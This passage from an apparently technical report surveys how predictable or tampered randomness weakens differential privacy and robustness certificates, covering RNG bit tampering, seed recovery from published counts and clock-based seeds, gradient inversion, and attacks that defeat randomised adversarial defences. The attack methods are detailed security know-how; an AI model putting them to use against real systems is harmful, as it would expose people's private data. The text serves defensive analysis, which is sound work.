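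Researchers are still finding faults like these. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses vulnerabilities in noise that several computers generate jointly using fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a constant number of digits after the point. Mironov had considered fixed-point arithmetic immune to the original attack. The paper also cites an audit that found finite-precision flaws in Apple's privacy framework. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that the fixes in Opacus, OpenDP and diffprivlib still leave a mismatch between the theory and the computation.

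### Rounding errors in robustness certificates

Rounding can also make a certified radius too large. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, the exact safe radius is the distance from the input to the boundary. A computer rounds that distance up about half the time. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched the gap between the exact and rounded radii and found adversarial examples inside the stated radius for about half of their random linear classifiers. The rate fell to about 5 per cent when they also guarded against rounding when measuring the attacker's change.

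These violations can be extremely small. One digit image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the altered image was 333.6087764918924 away from the original. Calculating a lower and an upper bound at every step and certifying only the lower one reduced the attack's success to zero.

The same team reported success rates of up to 21 per cent against randomised smoothing, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The highest rate came from certificates based on only 100 noisy copies and very strong noise, with a standard deviation of 7 on pixels between 0 and 1. With 10,000 copies, the rate fell to 4.8 per cent. Using more copies would shrink random variation in the vote in this way, but not rounding error in the radius. The paper does not separate the two effects.

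*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a clearer example. Its classifier subtracts 210/255 from a noisy pixel value, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original noisy value. It always does if the noise was added to 210/255, but often doesn't if the noise was added to another value. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, smoothing certified that the majority answer would stay the same within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but it changed at 0, only 0.82 away. The certificate was wrong because the classifier was detecting rounding patterns that the smoothing theorem assumes do not exist.

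They extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Every one received a certified radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a test set it had seen in advance. For the ordinary classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, the faulty and corrected procedures gave almost identical results, so the fault probably poses little risk to an honest developer.

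Their correction draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole number, using a high-precision table of probabilities. It needs only fair random bits, from any source. When they reused one set of noise for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. The radius for the rigged example fell to 0.6, so it no longer reaches 0.

### Tampering with PCG64

Dahiya and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by tampering with the noise. Their attacker controls the random number generator that the victim uses for smoothing, but not the model or the images. They suggest that an attacker could gain this control through, for example, a cloud provider, a software library or deliberately induced memory errors. The attacker can then inflate the radius to make a fragile prediction look robust, or shrink it so that the victim wastes computation on more noisy copies or rejects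 a sound prediction.

They first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions. Uniform noise inflated many radii but ruined accuracy, which a user would notice. The subtler attacks added a few lines to NumPy's version of PCG64 and altered the bits that the Ziggurat uses:

- **Sign bit.** Some negative samples become positive, which skews the noise to one side. If all of them do, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 brightens the image by 0.20 on average, but its spread falls to 0.15. The noisy copies look more alike, so the classifier tends to agree with itself more often.
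- **Strip number.** Halving it moves the sample into a narrower strip. Strip 100 becomes strip 50, and the earlier sample of 0.54 becomes about 0.40. More samples fall near zero, which raises the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are relative to its spread.
- **Position bits.** Shifting positions towards the outer ends of the strips leaves fewer samples near zero and lowers the kurtosis.

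The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 test images, a standard classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. The table gives the share of images whose radius grew by more than half, counting only images to which the tampered and untampered procedures assigned the same class. The last column gives the number of million-bit sequences, out of 1,000, that passed NIST's test that counts ones.

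| Change | Applied to | Radius inflated over 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Sequences passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative made positive | Every negative sample | 28% | 81.2 times | 0 |
| Negative made positive | Every second negative | 22% | 36.3 times | 0 |
| Negative made positive | Every third negative | 14% | 27.4 times | 3 |
| Negative made positive | Every fifth negative | 9% | 18.1 times | 299 |
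| Strip number halved | Every sample | 26% | 40.7 times | 0 |
| Strip number halved | Every second sample | 14% | 15.8 times | 0 |
| Strip number halved | Every third sample | 10% | 10.5 times | 0 |
| Strip number halved | Every fifth sample | 7% | 6.1 times | 309 |

Changing the position bits had a much smaller effect, inflating at most 4 per cent of radii by more than half. The paper's figures for this attack are inconsistent. At one setting, 2 per cent of images are listed with radii inflated 1.5 to 2 times, but the largest inflation is listed as 1.38 times.

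The 81-fold figure comes from a single image that had almost no certificate originally. With 10,000 copies and this noise level, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.80, so the original radius must have been below 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps in one colour value. The shares in the table are better evidence of the danger. Dahiya and colleagues infer the risk from Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, where an attacker found adversarial examples 17 per cent of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53 per cent at twice the radius. Dahiya and colleagues did not search for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii.

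Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the subtler changes. The untampered procedure classified 374 of the 500 images correctly. With every fifth strip number halved, 369 of those were still correct, one was wrong and four received no answer.

### What the tests detected

Dahiya and colleagues write in their abstract that NIST's suggested tests fail to detect the attack, but their results show that detection depends on sequence length. At a million bits, three of the 15 tests detected every variant: the count of ones, the runs test, and the cumulative sums test, which tracks the running balance of ones and zeros. The two subtlest changes were clearly detectable only above about 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits.

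Making every fifth negative sample positive changes one bit in a tenth of all words. A million bits contain 15,625 words, so about 1,560 ones become zeros, a shift of 3.1 standard deviations. About 29 per cent of sequences should therefore still pass, and 299 of 1,000 did. At 100,000 bits the shift is only one standard deviation, and about 94 per cent should pass. The version behind the 81-fold figure changes five times as many words and would go undetected by this test only in sequences of roughly a thousand bits or fewer.

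A test designed for the Ziggurat would be much more sensitive. After the subtlest sign attack, the ninth bit is 1 only 40 per cent of the time. Counting that bit alone in 1,000 words (64,000 bits) would show a shift of more than six standard deviations. NIST's count also includes the 63 normal bits in each word, which makes the shift harder to detect.

Dahiya and colleagues also ran the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data follow a bell curve, on 5,000 finished samples from each of the sign and strip variants. Every variant failed except the one that halved every fifth strip number, which passed with a p-value of 0.045. In a larger experiment, with 1,000 runs of each of six normality tests, every variant failed all six tests by 100,000 samples. The unmodified PCG64 also failed one of the six at that size, so a failure does not prove tampering.

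Better statistical tests would still miss some attacks. Without the secret direction, no efficient test can distinguish Sun and He's altered Gaussian noise, described earlier, from ordinary Gaussian noise. Their attacker plants the code in a privacy library and needs no access to the data or the server's network traffic, because the published answers leak the information. The attack works even with perfectly random bits, because the backdoor is in the step that turns those bits into noise. Sun and He therefore recommend open-source libraries, formal proofs that the code matches its specification, and cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right program.

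### Whether hardware would be safer

The attack on PCG64 makes the noise's distribution wrong without making the noise easier to predict. It requires control of the generator, and an attacker with that access might be able to change the model or the reported radius directly. Still, one altered library could affect many users, and a review of the model alone would not find the alteration.

As noted earlier, Dahiya and colleagues wrongly describe PCG64 as NIST-certified and cryptographically secure. The mistake does not affect the experiment, because the added code alters each word after PCG64 has produced it. The same code would work on the output of AES or a quantum device.

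Tampering is often easier to detect in software than in a hardware generator. An auditor can run an unmodified copy of PCG64 from the same seed and compare the outputs. Even the subtlest changes affect about one word in five or ten, so the outputs would usually differ within a few dozen words. A hardware generator has no correct output to compare against, so an auditor has to rely on the physical models and continuous checks that the standards describe.

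Comparing outputs would not expose a backdoor in the algorithm's published design. The generator Dual_EC_DRBG had two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplied both by a secret number s, published most of sQ as output and used sP to set its next state. Anyone who had chosen the points so that P = dQ could guess the few missing bits of sQ, multiply it by d to get sP, and then predict all later output.

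Dahiya and colleagues recount that cryptographers had criticised the design by 2005, before NIST published the first official version of the standard. The security company RSA nevertheless made it the default in its BSAFE library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described Bullrun, a secret US National Security Agency programme to weaken encryption standards. Outsiders could analyse the algorithm because it was published, but the warnings did not prevent its use.

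Chips can hide a similar weakness, with no published design to examine. Suppose someone at the factory altered a chip like Intel's, which seeds AES from physical noise, so that all but 32 bits of each seed stayed constant. The output would still pass every standard test, and the physical source would appear to work normally because the fault comes later in the circuit. But the attacker could quickly try every possible seed. Changing the electrical properties of a few transistors can do this without altering the layout visible under an ordinary microscope.

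A change like this requires access to the chip's design or manufacture, which is harder to get than access to a software library. Mixing the chip's bits with bits from an independent source also protects against it, as long as that source is sound and the chip cannot read its output. Mixing does not protect against tampering with the shaping code, which runs afterwards.

Smoothing noise can be public, and a pseudorandom generator with a published seed is the easiest option to audit because anyone can recompute the certificate. The auditor should choose the seed after the company has fixed its model and test images. Otherwise the company could try a thousand seeds and might find one that gives too large a radius. Replaying hardware noise would mean storing about 120 gigabytes of random bits for each ImageNet-sized image. Privacy noise needs a secret seed, but an auditor can still check the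 code with a public seed before the system switches to a secret one for real data.

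## Differential privacy when the noise can be predicted

Privacy noise needs a secret seed because anyone who can regenerate the noise can subtract it and read the exact answer. Adding more noise does not help, since someone with the seed can subtract noise of scale 1,000 as easily as noise of scale 10. A physical source of randomness does not help either if the server keeps a copy of the noise in a log or checkpoint and an attacker obtains that copy.

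### Finding a seed from two counts

Suppose an agency publishes a count of people as 10,006.283946, using Laplace noise of scale 10 from a generator with a 32-bit seed. An attacker knows the software but not the seed. For each of the 4.3 billion possible seeds, the attacker generates the noise and subtracts it from the published number. One seed gives noise of −3.117502, which would make the true count 10,009.401448. A count of people must be a whole number, so the attacker rules out that seed. Another seed gives noise of 5.283946, which would make the true count 10,001.000000, so it remains a candidate.

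If the attacker accepts anything within one millionth of a whole number, a wrong seed has two chances in a million of passing by chance, so about 8,600 of the 4.3 billion pass. If the agency publishes a second count with noise from the same seed, the attacker can repeat the test on those seeds. On average, 0.017 wrong seeds pass both tests, so about 98 times in 100 only the right seed is left. The attacker can then use it to recover both true counts and every other count whose noise came from that seed. A cryptographically secure generator would not prevent this, as Holohan warns.

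The calculation assumes that the noise has finely spaced fractional values and that the agency publishes enough decimals to show them. If the agency adds whole-number noise or rounds its results, every seed leaves a whole number and the test is useless. The attacker then needs outside knowledge, such as the few cells known to be zero in the earlier census example. The calculation also assumes that the wrong seeds produce independent noise, with fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A poor generator may produce related noise from neighbouring seeds, and groups of wrong seeds could then pass the test together.

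Sometimes an attacker needs to know only the size of the noise. The timing attack by Jin and colleagues reveals roughly how large the noise is, but not its sign. If the published count is 10,006 and the noise has size 5, the true count is either 10,001 or 10,011. An attacker who already knew that it was 10,000 or 10,001 can now tell that it is 10,001.

Searching every possible 128-bit seed is infeasible, but an attacker can still predict the noise if the generator is weak. Garfinkel and Leclerc sketch an attack on the Mersenne Twister that uses the many empty cells in a detailed census table. Each noise sample uses two of the generator's 32-bit outputs. An attacker who finds a run of 313 cells known to be zero can work backwards from the first 312 to the 624 outputs that reveal the generator's internal state. The attacker then checks the result against the last cell and uses the state to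 compute the noise in the other cells.

Garfinkel and Leclerc call this attack "not immediately practical", because the attacker still has to convert each noise value back into the generator's exact output. Whole-number noise would make this conversion much harder. At a scale of 10, each cell carries about 5.8 bits of information instead of 64, so the attacker would need at least 3,400 empty cells and a more complicated calculation.

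### What a device in federated learning can see

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many devices. Each device computes an update from its own data, clips it to a maximum length and sends it back. In the most common private version, the server adds the updates together, adds noise to the sum, uses the result to change the model and sends out the new model.

A participating device never sees another device's update, but it sees the model before and after a round. If the server takes a plain gradient step, the model changes by the noisy average update multiplied by the learning rate, so a device that knows the learning rate can recover the noisy average exactly. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024) proves that these noisy gradients are at least as useful to an attacker as the models, because anyone can compute the models from the gradients.

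Gradients are not whole numbers, so the attacker needs another way to recognise the right seed. Suppose the model has a million parameters, and the server adds up updates from 100 devices, each clipped to length 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to every parameter. The noise vector has a length of about 4,000, while the sum of the updates has a length of at most 100. Subtracting the right noise therefore shrinks the noisy sum from about 4,000 to 100 or less, while subtracting noise from a wrong seed lengthens it to about 5,700. Stronger noise widens this gap and makes the right seed easier to recognise. If the updates are spread evenly over the parameters, a dozen parameters are enough to pick out one seed among ten million.

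An attacker who subtracts the predicted noise is left with the exact sum of the clipped updates, and a single update can reveal its training data almost directly. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias to each output, one training example gives a gradient of δᵢxⱼ for the weight between input j and output i, and δᵢ for the bias, where δᵢ is the rate at which the error changes with that output. Dividing the first by the second gives the input xⱼ. If the weight's gradient is 0.06 and the bias's is 0.10, the input, say a pixel, had the value 0.6. Clipping shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 would hide both numbers, but the division works again once the attacker has subtracted the noise.

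For more complicated networks, attackers start with a made-up input and adjust it until it produces the gradient they observed. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) describes several such attacks that let a curious server reconstruct a device's input exactly if the updates contain no noise. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) uses a similar search against noisy gradients. It minimises a function whose solution would be the target record if the gradients contained no noise, and an attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it to get those noiseless gradients.

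Summing updates from many devices still gives some protection. With 100 updates in the sum, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradients gives a weighted blend of inputs, not one person's photograph. But an attacker who knows the other updates can subtract them too. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) studies such an attacker, who knows every record except the target and knows which of those records the server sampled. After the subtraction, only the target's clipped gradient and the noise remain. In the paper's simple linear model, the gradient is the record itself, so removing the noise would leave the record, perhaps scaled down by clipping.

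### A seed taken from the server's clock

In February 2026, Prabhu and colleagues described how a participant might predict the noise in TensorFlow Federated, Google's library for federated learning. In their scenario, the server sets the noise seed from its clock and adds a fixed amount each round. A malicious participant observes the noisy model updates and estimates when the server started. If the participant can narrow the start time to a ten-second window and the clock counts microseconds, there are ten million possible seeds, or about 23 bits. The participant can try them all offline, regenerate the noise for each round and subtract it.

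Prabhu and colleagues argue this from the library's design and report no experiment in which they recovered a seed or a gradient. The search would take about ten seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Hiding the starting time better would not help much, because a hundred machines at that speed could search every microsecond of a day (86.4 billion) in about 15 minutes.

TensorFlow's documentation supports the scenario for part of the library. Two of its methods for adding privacy noise, both using tree aggregation, base their seed on the system time unless the programmer supplies one. The two ordinary Gaussian methods list no seed option, so the documentation does not show that they share the weakness. For programmers who write their own server-side noise code, TensorFlow's *random noise generation* tutorial recommends a helper that by default combines a microsecond timestamp with a counter.

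Tree aggregation adds noise to the running total of updates. It arranges the rounds in a binary tree, draws noise for each node and combines a few nodes for each total. After 1,000 rounds, the total contains at most ten noise samples instead of 1,000. An attacker has to reproduce the tree as well as the noise, but the public code specifies how to build the tree. TensorFlow's noise generator raises its seed by one at each step, so an attacker who finds one seed can work out all the others. A device that joins late could therefore remove the noise from any earlier versions of the model it can obtain.

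According to its *federated compute* repository, Google writes its own federated programs in this library. The default is therefore worth fixing, but Google's systems may not seed their noise from a clock, because a deployment can supply its own seed or generate its noise elsewhere.

Alternatively, the devices can add the noise. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, describe a system in which each device adds a share of the noise and a cryptographic protocol reveals only the noisy sum to the server. An attacker would then have to predict the noise on many devices. If 100 devices contribute equally and the attacker can predict the noise from 60 of them, the noise from the other 40 still has about 63 per cent of the intended standard deviation.

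### When only the final model is public

Many organisations train a model on their own servers and release only the final parameters. The standard DP-SGD calculation gives no stronger privacy guarantee in this case, because it assumes the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* notes that researchers have proved a stronger guarantee for some mathematically simple settings when only the final model is released. That guarantee also depends on noise the attacker cannot predict.

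Once an attacker knows the noise, training is deterministic. An attacker who also knows the starting parameters, the batches and every record except the target can run the training twice, with and without the target, and see which run reproduces the published model. Differential privacy is supposed to protect against this well-informed attacker.

An attacker who knows little about the other records gains much less. Subtracting the accumulated noise leaves the combined effect of thousands of gradients, each computed on an intermediate model that the attacker never saw. The division that recovered a pixel from one gradient would produce, at best, a blend of many records. The published model would protect its training data roughly as well as a model trained without noise, which can still reveal something about that data.

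Checking candidate seeds also becomes slower, because the attacker has to add up the noise from every step. With 10,000 steps and 10,000 parameters, each seed requires 100 million noise samples. Testing ten million seeds at a billion samples a second would take about 12 days. This estimate assumes a correlation of about 0.1 between the accumulated noise and the published parameters, but the correlation could be lower because later training steps may have undone much of the earlier noise.

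### Whether the choice of batches must stay secret

DP-SGD also chooses the records for each batch at random. If a record has a 1 per cent chance of entering a batch, an attacker who does not know the batches cannot tell whether a particular gradient involved that record. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains that this uncertainty protects people even when the batch does include their data. The effect is called privacy amplification by subsampling, and *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) states that it requires the choice of records to remain secret.

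The same paper gives a formula for the size of the effect. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes losses easy to add up and has a parameter α. One step with sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ normally costs αΔ²/(2σ²). Secret sampling at rate q reduces this, within certain limits on α, q and σ, to at most

2αq²Δ²/σ².

At a sampling rate of q = 0.01, keeping the batches secret makes the privacy loss from each step 2,500 times smaller. If the batches are public, a record incurs the full loss, but only in the 1 per cent of steps that use it. Its total privacy loss is then about 25 times what it would be with secret batches.

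In the example from Abadi and colleagues, with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, a typical record enters about 100 batches. If the attacker knows which ones, those 100 noisy gradients give the attacker as much information as a single gradient with a tenth of the noise, a standard deviation of 0.4 times the clipping bound. With δ fixed at 0.00001, ε rises from 1.26 to about 13.2. An attacker who starts with even odds and knows everything except whether the record is present could guess correctly about 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent when the batches are secret. This calculation assumes that the noise is perfectly unpredictable, so a secure noise generator is not enough if an attacker can predict the batches.

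Finding the seed for the batches would usually be harder than finding the seed for the noise, because including a particular record has only a faint effect, which the noise hides. But some systems reveal the batches directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of private collaborative learning, describes a fast sampling method that shows the servers which records they are using. The alternative, in which each participant samples its own data, requires more communication. According to *Counting on Dummies* (2026), the usual analysis requires even the batch size to stay hidden, but a federated server can often learn it by counting the messages it receives.

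Training methods differ in how much their privacy depends on secret batches. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes that amplification weakens as ε grows, and that larger batches usually improve privacy more efficiently than relying on small, secret ones. According to TensorFlow's *Module* page on tree aggregation, the method needs no assumption about sampling or shuffling. The two methods with clock-based default seeds therefore don't need secret batches, but their noise still has to be unpredictable.

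### Why audits miss a predictable seed

Developers often audit a differentially private program by attacking it. The auditor runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets, only one of which contains a target record, and tries to guess from each output which dataset was used. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) explains how the attack's success rate gives a lower bound on ε. If the attack wrongly reports the target as present a fraction F of the time, its rate of correct reports can be at most e^ε·F + δ. With ε = 0.1, a negligible δ and F = 40 per cent, the limit is 44.2 per cent. An auditor who measures 50 per cent over enough runs has shown that the program does not meet its stated privacy guarantee.

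Prabhu and colleagues tested whether such an audit would detect an insecure generator. They ran a tool called DeltaSiege on the Gaussian noise in Opacus, with a secure and an insecure generator, and with and without protection against floating-point attacks. They tried six combinations of ε and δ, with ten runs each. The table gives the total violations.

| | Secure generator | Insecure generator |
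|---|---|---|
| With floating-point protection | 36 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Without floating-point protection | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The tool clearly responded to the floating-point protection but not to the choice of generator, since the difference between 36 and 32 could easily be due to chance. Many violations remained with the protection switched on. Either the protection is incomplete or some of the alarms are false, and the experiment does not show which.

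An audit based on outputs cannot detect a predictable seed because it averages over seeds. If the auditor repeats a noisy count a million times on each of two datasets, with a new seed each time, the two histograms overlap as the theory requires, even if the seeds come from a clock. An attacker instead takes one published count and works out the noise in it. The audit would find the weakness only if it also searched for the seed.

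A few seeding faults do leave traces in the outputs. If the program uses the same seed every time, all the outputs for one dataset are identical. If it picks random 32-bit seeds, a million runs should contain about 116 pairs with exactly the same noise, whereas finely spaced noise from good seeds would almost never repeat. Checking for repeated noise does not detect clock seeds either, because each run starts at a different microsecond.

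Tests that inspect a program from the inside can still miss predictable noise. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two neighbouring datasets with identical randomness, so that any unexpected difference must come from the data. This works well for finding programming errors, but it cannot show whether an attacker could predict the randomness. The method also cannot replay bits from a hardware instruction or the operating system's generator unless the tester substitutes a controllable source. To find out whether a seed comes from the clock, someone has to read the code that sets it.

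### The lack of known thefts

One objection is that no theft of personal data by predicting the noise is publicly known. The published evidence consists largely of calculations, sketches and analogies. Prabhu and colleagues, for example, cite an attack on encryption as a precedent for guessing seeds taken from the clock. In the 1990s, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that Netscape's browser made its encryption keys from guessable values such as the time.

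Attackers may also have easier options than predicting the noise. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, none of which required predicting noise. In Synthcity, a library for synthetic data, one formula could set the noise to zero. In SmartNoise, a function removed extreme values from the data but then calculated its result from the original data, so one person's extreme values could change the result by far more than the noise was designed to hide.

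However, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would be very hard to detect. An attacker can download the published statistics and search for the seed at home, leaving none of the traces that a break-in might leave in a database's logs. Garfinkel and Leclerc likewise note that in privacy systems and cryptography generally, a compromised system is hard to distinguish from a working one.

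Developers can also be wrong about which attacks are practical. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes attacks on Diffix, a system that added noise to its answers to database queries. The attacks exploited how Diffix chose its noise and did not require guessing a seed. Diffix's makers acknowledged the first attack but called it impractical because real datasets would rarely meet its assumptions. The researchers then developed a second attack that automatically checked whether its assumptions held, and it worked well on a wide range of real datasets.

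Some organisations have replaced insecure random number generators as a precaution. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) describes how the project's developers modified PrivBayes, the algorithm that generated the synthetic birth records. Its existing code used the standard C library's random number generator, which is not secure, so they switched to the secure generator built into Windows.

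## Adversarial inputs: whether unpredictable noise helps

To remove privacy noise, an attacker has to know the particular sample the defence drew, but finding an adversarial example usually doesn't require this. The attacker wants an input that the model tends to get wrong, and that depends on the noise's distribution, which defenders often publish. Without predicting the noise, an attacker who can only send queries can repeat them and average the answers, and one with a copy of the model can optimise the input against many random draws at once.

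### Averaging repeated answers

Suppose a classifier's true score for the correct class is 2.0, and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every answer. The attacker nudges the image, and the true score drops to 1.9. If the attacker compares one noisy answer for each version, the original scores higher only 56 per cent of the time. If the attacker sends each version 100 times and averages the answers, the standard deviation of the noise in each average falls to 0.5/√100, or 0.05, and the original scores higher 92 per cent of the time. These percentages are the same whether the noise comes from the Mersenne Twister, AES or a thermal source.

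An attacker who could predict the noise could subtract it and measure the drop exactly with two queries, instead of estimating it with 200. In this case, predicting the noise saves queries but reveals nothing that a patient attacker could not find out with more of them. Using fewer queries still matters if the service charges for them, limits them or watches for suspicious patterns.

Attackers can also defeat random labels by averaging repeated answers. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe an older idea, a filter that deliberately gives the correct prediction only 80 per cent of the time. If the filter answers yes or no, an attacker who asks the same question eleven times and takes the majority answer will be right 98.8 per cent of the time. Honest users, who ask once, get a wrong answer 20 per cent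 of the time.

If the defence adds noise to the input instead, averaging gives the mean score over noisy copies of the image, not the score of the clean image. The attacker usually wants this mean, because the finished adversarial example must also work after the defence adds noise to it.

### Optimising against many draws

A white-box attacker can run the model privately, without querying the real system. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, and pulls the result back if it is too far from the original image. Random noise disrupts this because each gradient is computed for a single draw of the noise, and the next draw can give a different gradient.

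Expectation over transformation, a technique from Anish Athalye and colleagues, averages the gradients from several draws before each step:

x ← x + a · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(x + vⱼ), y) ).

Here x is the image, a is the step size, L is the error when the correct class is y, and v₁ to vₘ are noise samples from the attacker's own generator. These samples only have to follow the same distribution as the defender's, not match their values.

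Many randomised defences fail even when the attacker does not average over the noise at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), repeated earlier attacks on five such defences without this averaging, and the attacks still succeeded on 96.1 to 100 per cent of images. They beat one defence with 200 gradient computations, where earlier researchers had used 30,000. In a simpler test, the defence rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Fifty attack steps without averaging worked as well as ten steps that each averaged five random draws. An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the noise across those steps.

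Averaging becomes useful to attackers when a defence is much more random. The defence BaRT combines 25 kinds of random transformation, and attackers needed three years and a complicated method to break it. But heavy randomness makes the classifier less accurate, so developers retrain it on randomised images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the protection, and prove it for a simple case.

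In their example, each input is a single number. The two classes follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the number's sign to choose the class. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1. The table gives the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct answers that survive an attack | Correct under attack |
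|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority of many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, the share of correct answers that survive an attack. Noise seems to raise this share, but the gain disappears with retraining and voting. The share rises mainly because noise makes the classifier get easily attacked inputs wrong before any attack. The last column shows that the undefended classifier gets more inputs right under attack than either single-draw version.

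### Noise against black-box queries

Noise is more likely to help against black-box attackers, who must query the model for every estimate. Qin and colleagues proposed Random Noise Defense, which adds Gaussian noise to each incoming query, and derived an upper bound on the number of queries a slope-estimating attack needs. The bound grows with (r + 0.71)², where r is the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the change the attacker makes to the input to estimate the slope. Raising r from 1 to 20 multiplies the bound by about 150.

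The defence also combines well with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. The Square attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help the attack. On CIFAR-10, it failed against an adversarially trained classifier 49.9 per cent of the time without added noise and 73.0 per cent with it. The noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 89.5 to 87.4 per cent. These attackers could average up to ten of the classifier's answers.

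In a separate test, Qin and colleagues tried averaging against ordinary classifiers with noise of 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed. NES is a common slope-estimating attack.

| Attack and dataset | No repeats | 5 answers averaged | 10 answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 30.1 | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| Square, ImageNet | 35.3 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
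| NES, CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| NES, ImageNet | 76.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 |

Averaging greatly helped the Square attack but did little for NES, which had fewer steps left after using its queries on repeats. When the query limit rose in proportion to the number of repeats, NES's failure rate when averaging ten answers fell to 34.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69.1 per cent on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, and their theory includes an error term that remains however often the attacker repeats a query. But that term is part of an upper bound on the attacker's error, so it does not show that an attacker who keeps repeating queries must fail.

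Ten repeats are also very few for this test. The NES nudge was 0.001, a twentieth of the defender's noise, so reducing the noise to the size of the nudge would take about 20², or 400, repeats. With a nudge of 0.01, four repeats would be enough. Larger nudges make the slope estimates cruder, which limits how large a nudge an attacker can use.

A later defence adds the noise to a network's hidden features instead of its input. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on ordinary images at about 95 per cent for both. After 10,000 queries of the Square attack, one network kept 27.1 per cent accuracy with input noise and 58.4 per cent with feature noise. When the attacker used the same number of queries but averaged the results ten at a time, accuracy fell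 to 3.2 per cent with input noise and 23.1 per cent with feature noise.

Some attackers see only the predicted label. HopSkipJump, an efficient attack for this setting, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and searches along the line to the target image for the point where the label changes. It then estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points and moves closer to the target. One wrong label can ruin the search. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) reports that randomly changing one predicted label in 20 on images of handwritten digits raised the typical change to the image that HopSkipJump needed to fool the model from 0.006 to 0.022.

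PopSkipJump is their version for noisy classifiers. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line, and sends whichever query should reveal most about the curve. It then uses the estimated noise to calculate how many nearby points it needs to find a direction as accurately as it would without noise. If the defence flips each label with probability e, this number grows as 1/(1 − 2e)² under their formula. The attacker needs about 1.6 times as many points when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40 per cent are. In the digit test, PopSkipJump's typical change stayed at 0.006 even with 10 per cent of labels flipped.

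Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked classifiers protected by Gaussian input noise, random cropping and resizing, and randomly switched-off network units, and found that the defences gave "almost no extra robustness". At high noise levels, though, a single attack could take a million queries, 100 times the limit that Qin and colleagues set. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about how many queries an attacker can make.

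Limits on individual accounts may not settle that. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on preventing model copying, cites Anthropic's disclosure that one copying campaign ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

### Repeated attempts and fixed noise

Fresh noise also gives an attacker another chance with each attempt. If a classifier gets an attacked image right 99 per cent of the time, the probability that it errs at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One error is enough to get a banned image past a filter. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this benefit of repeated attempts the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

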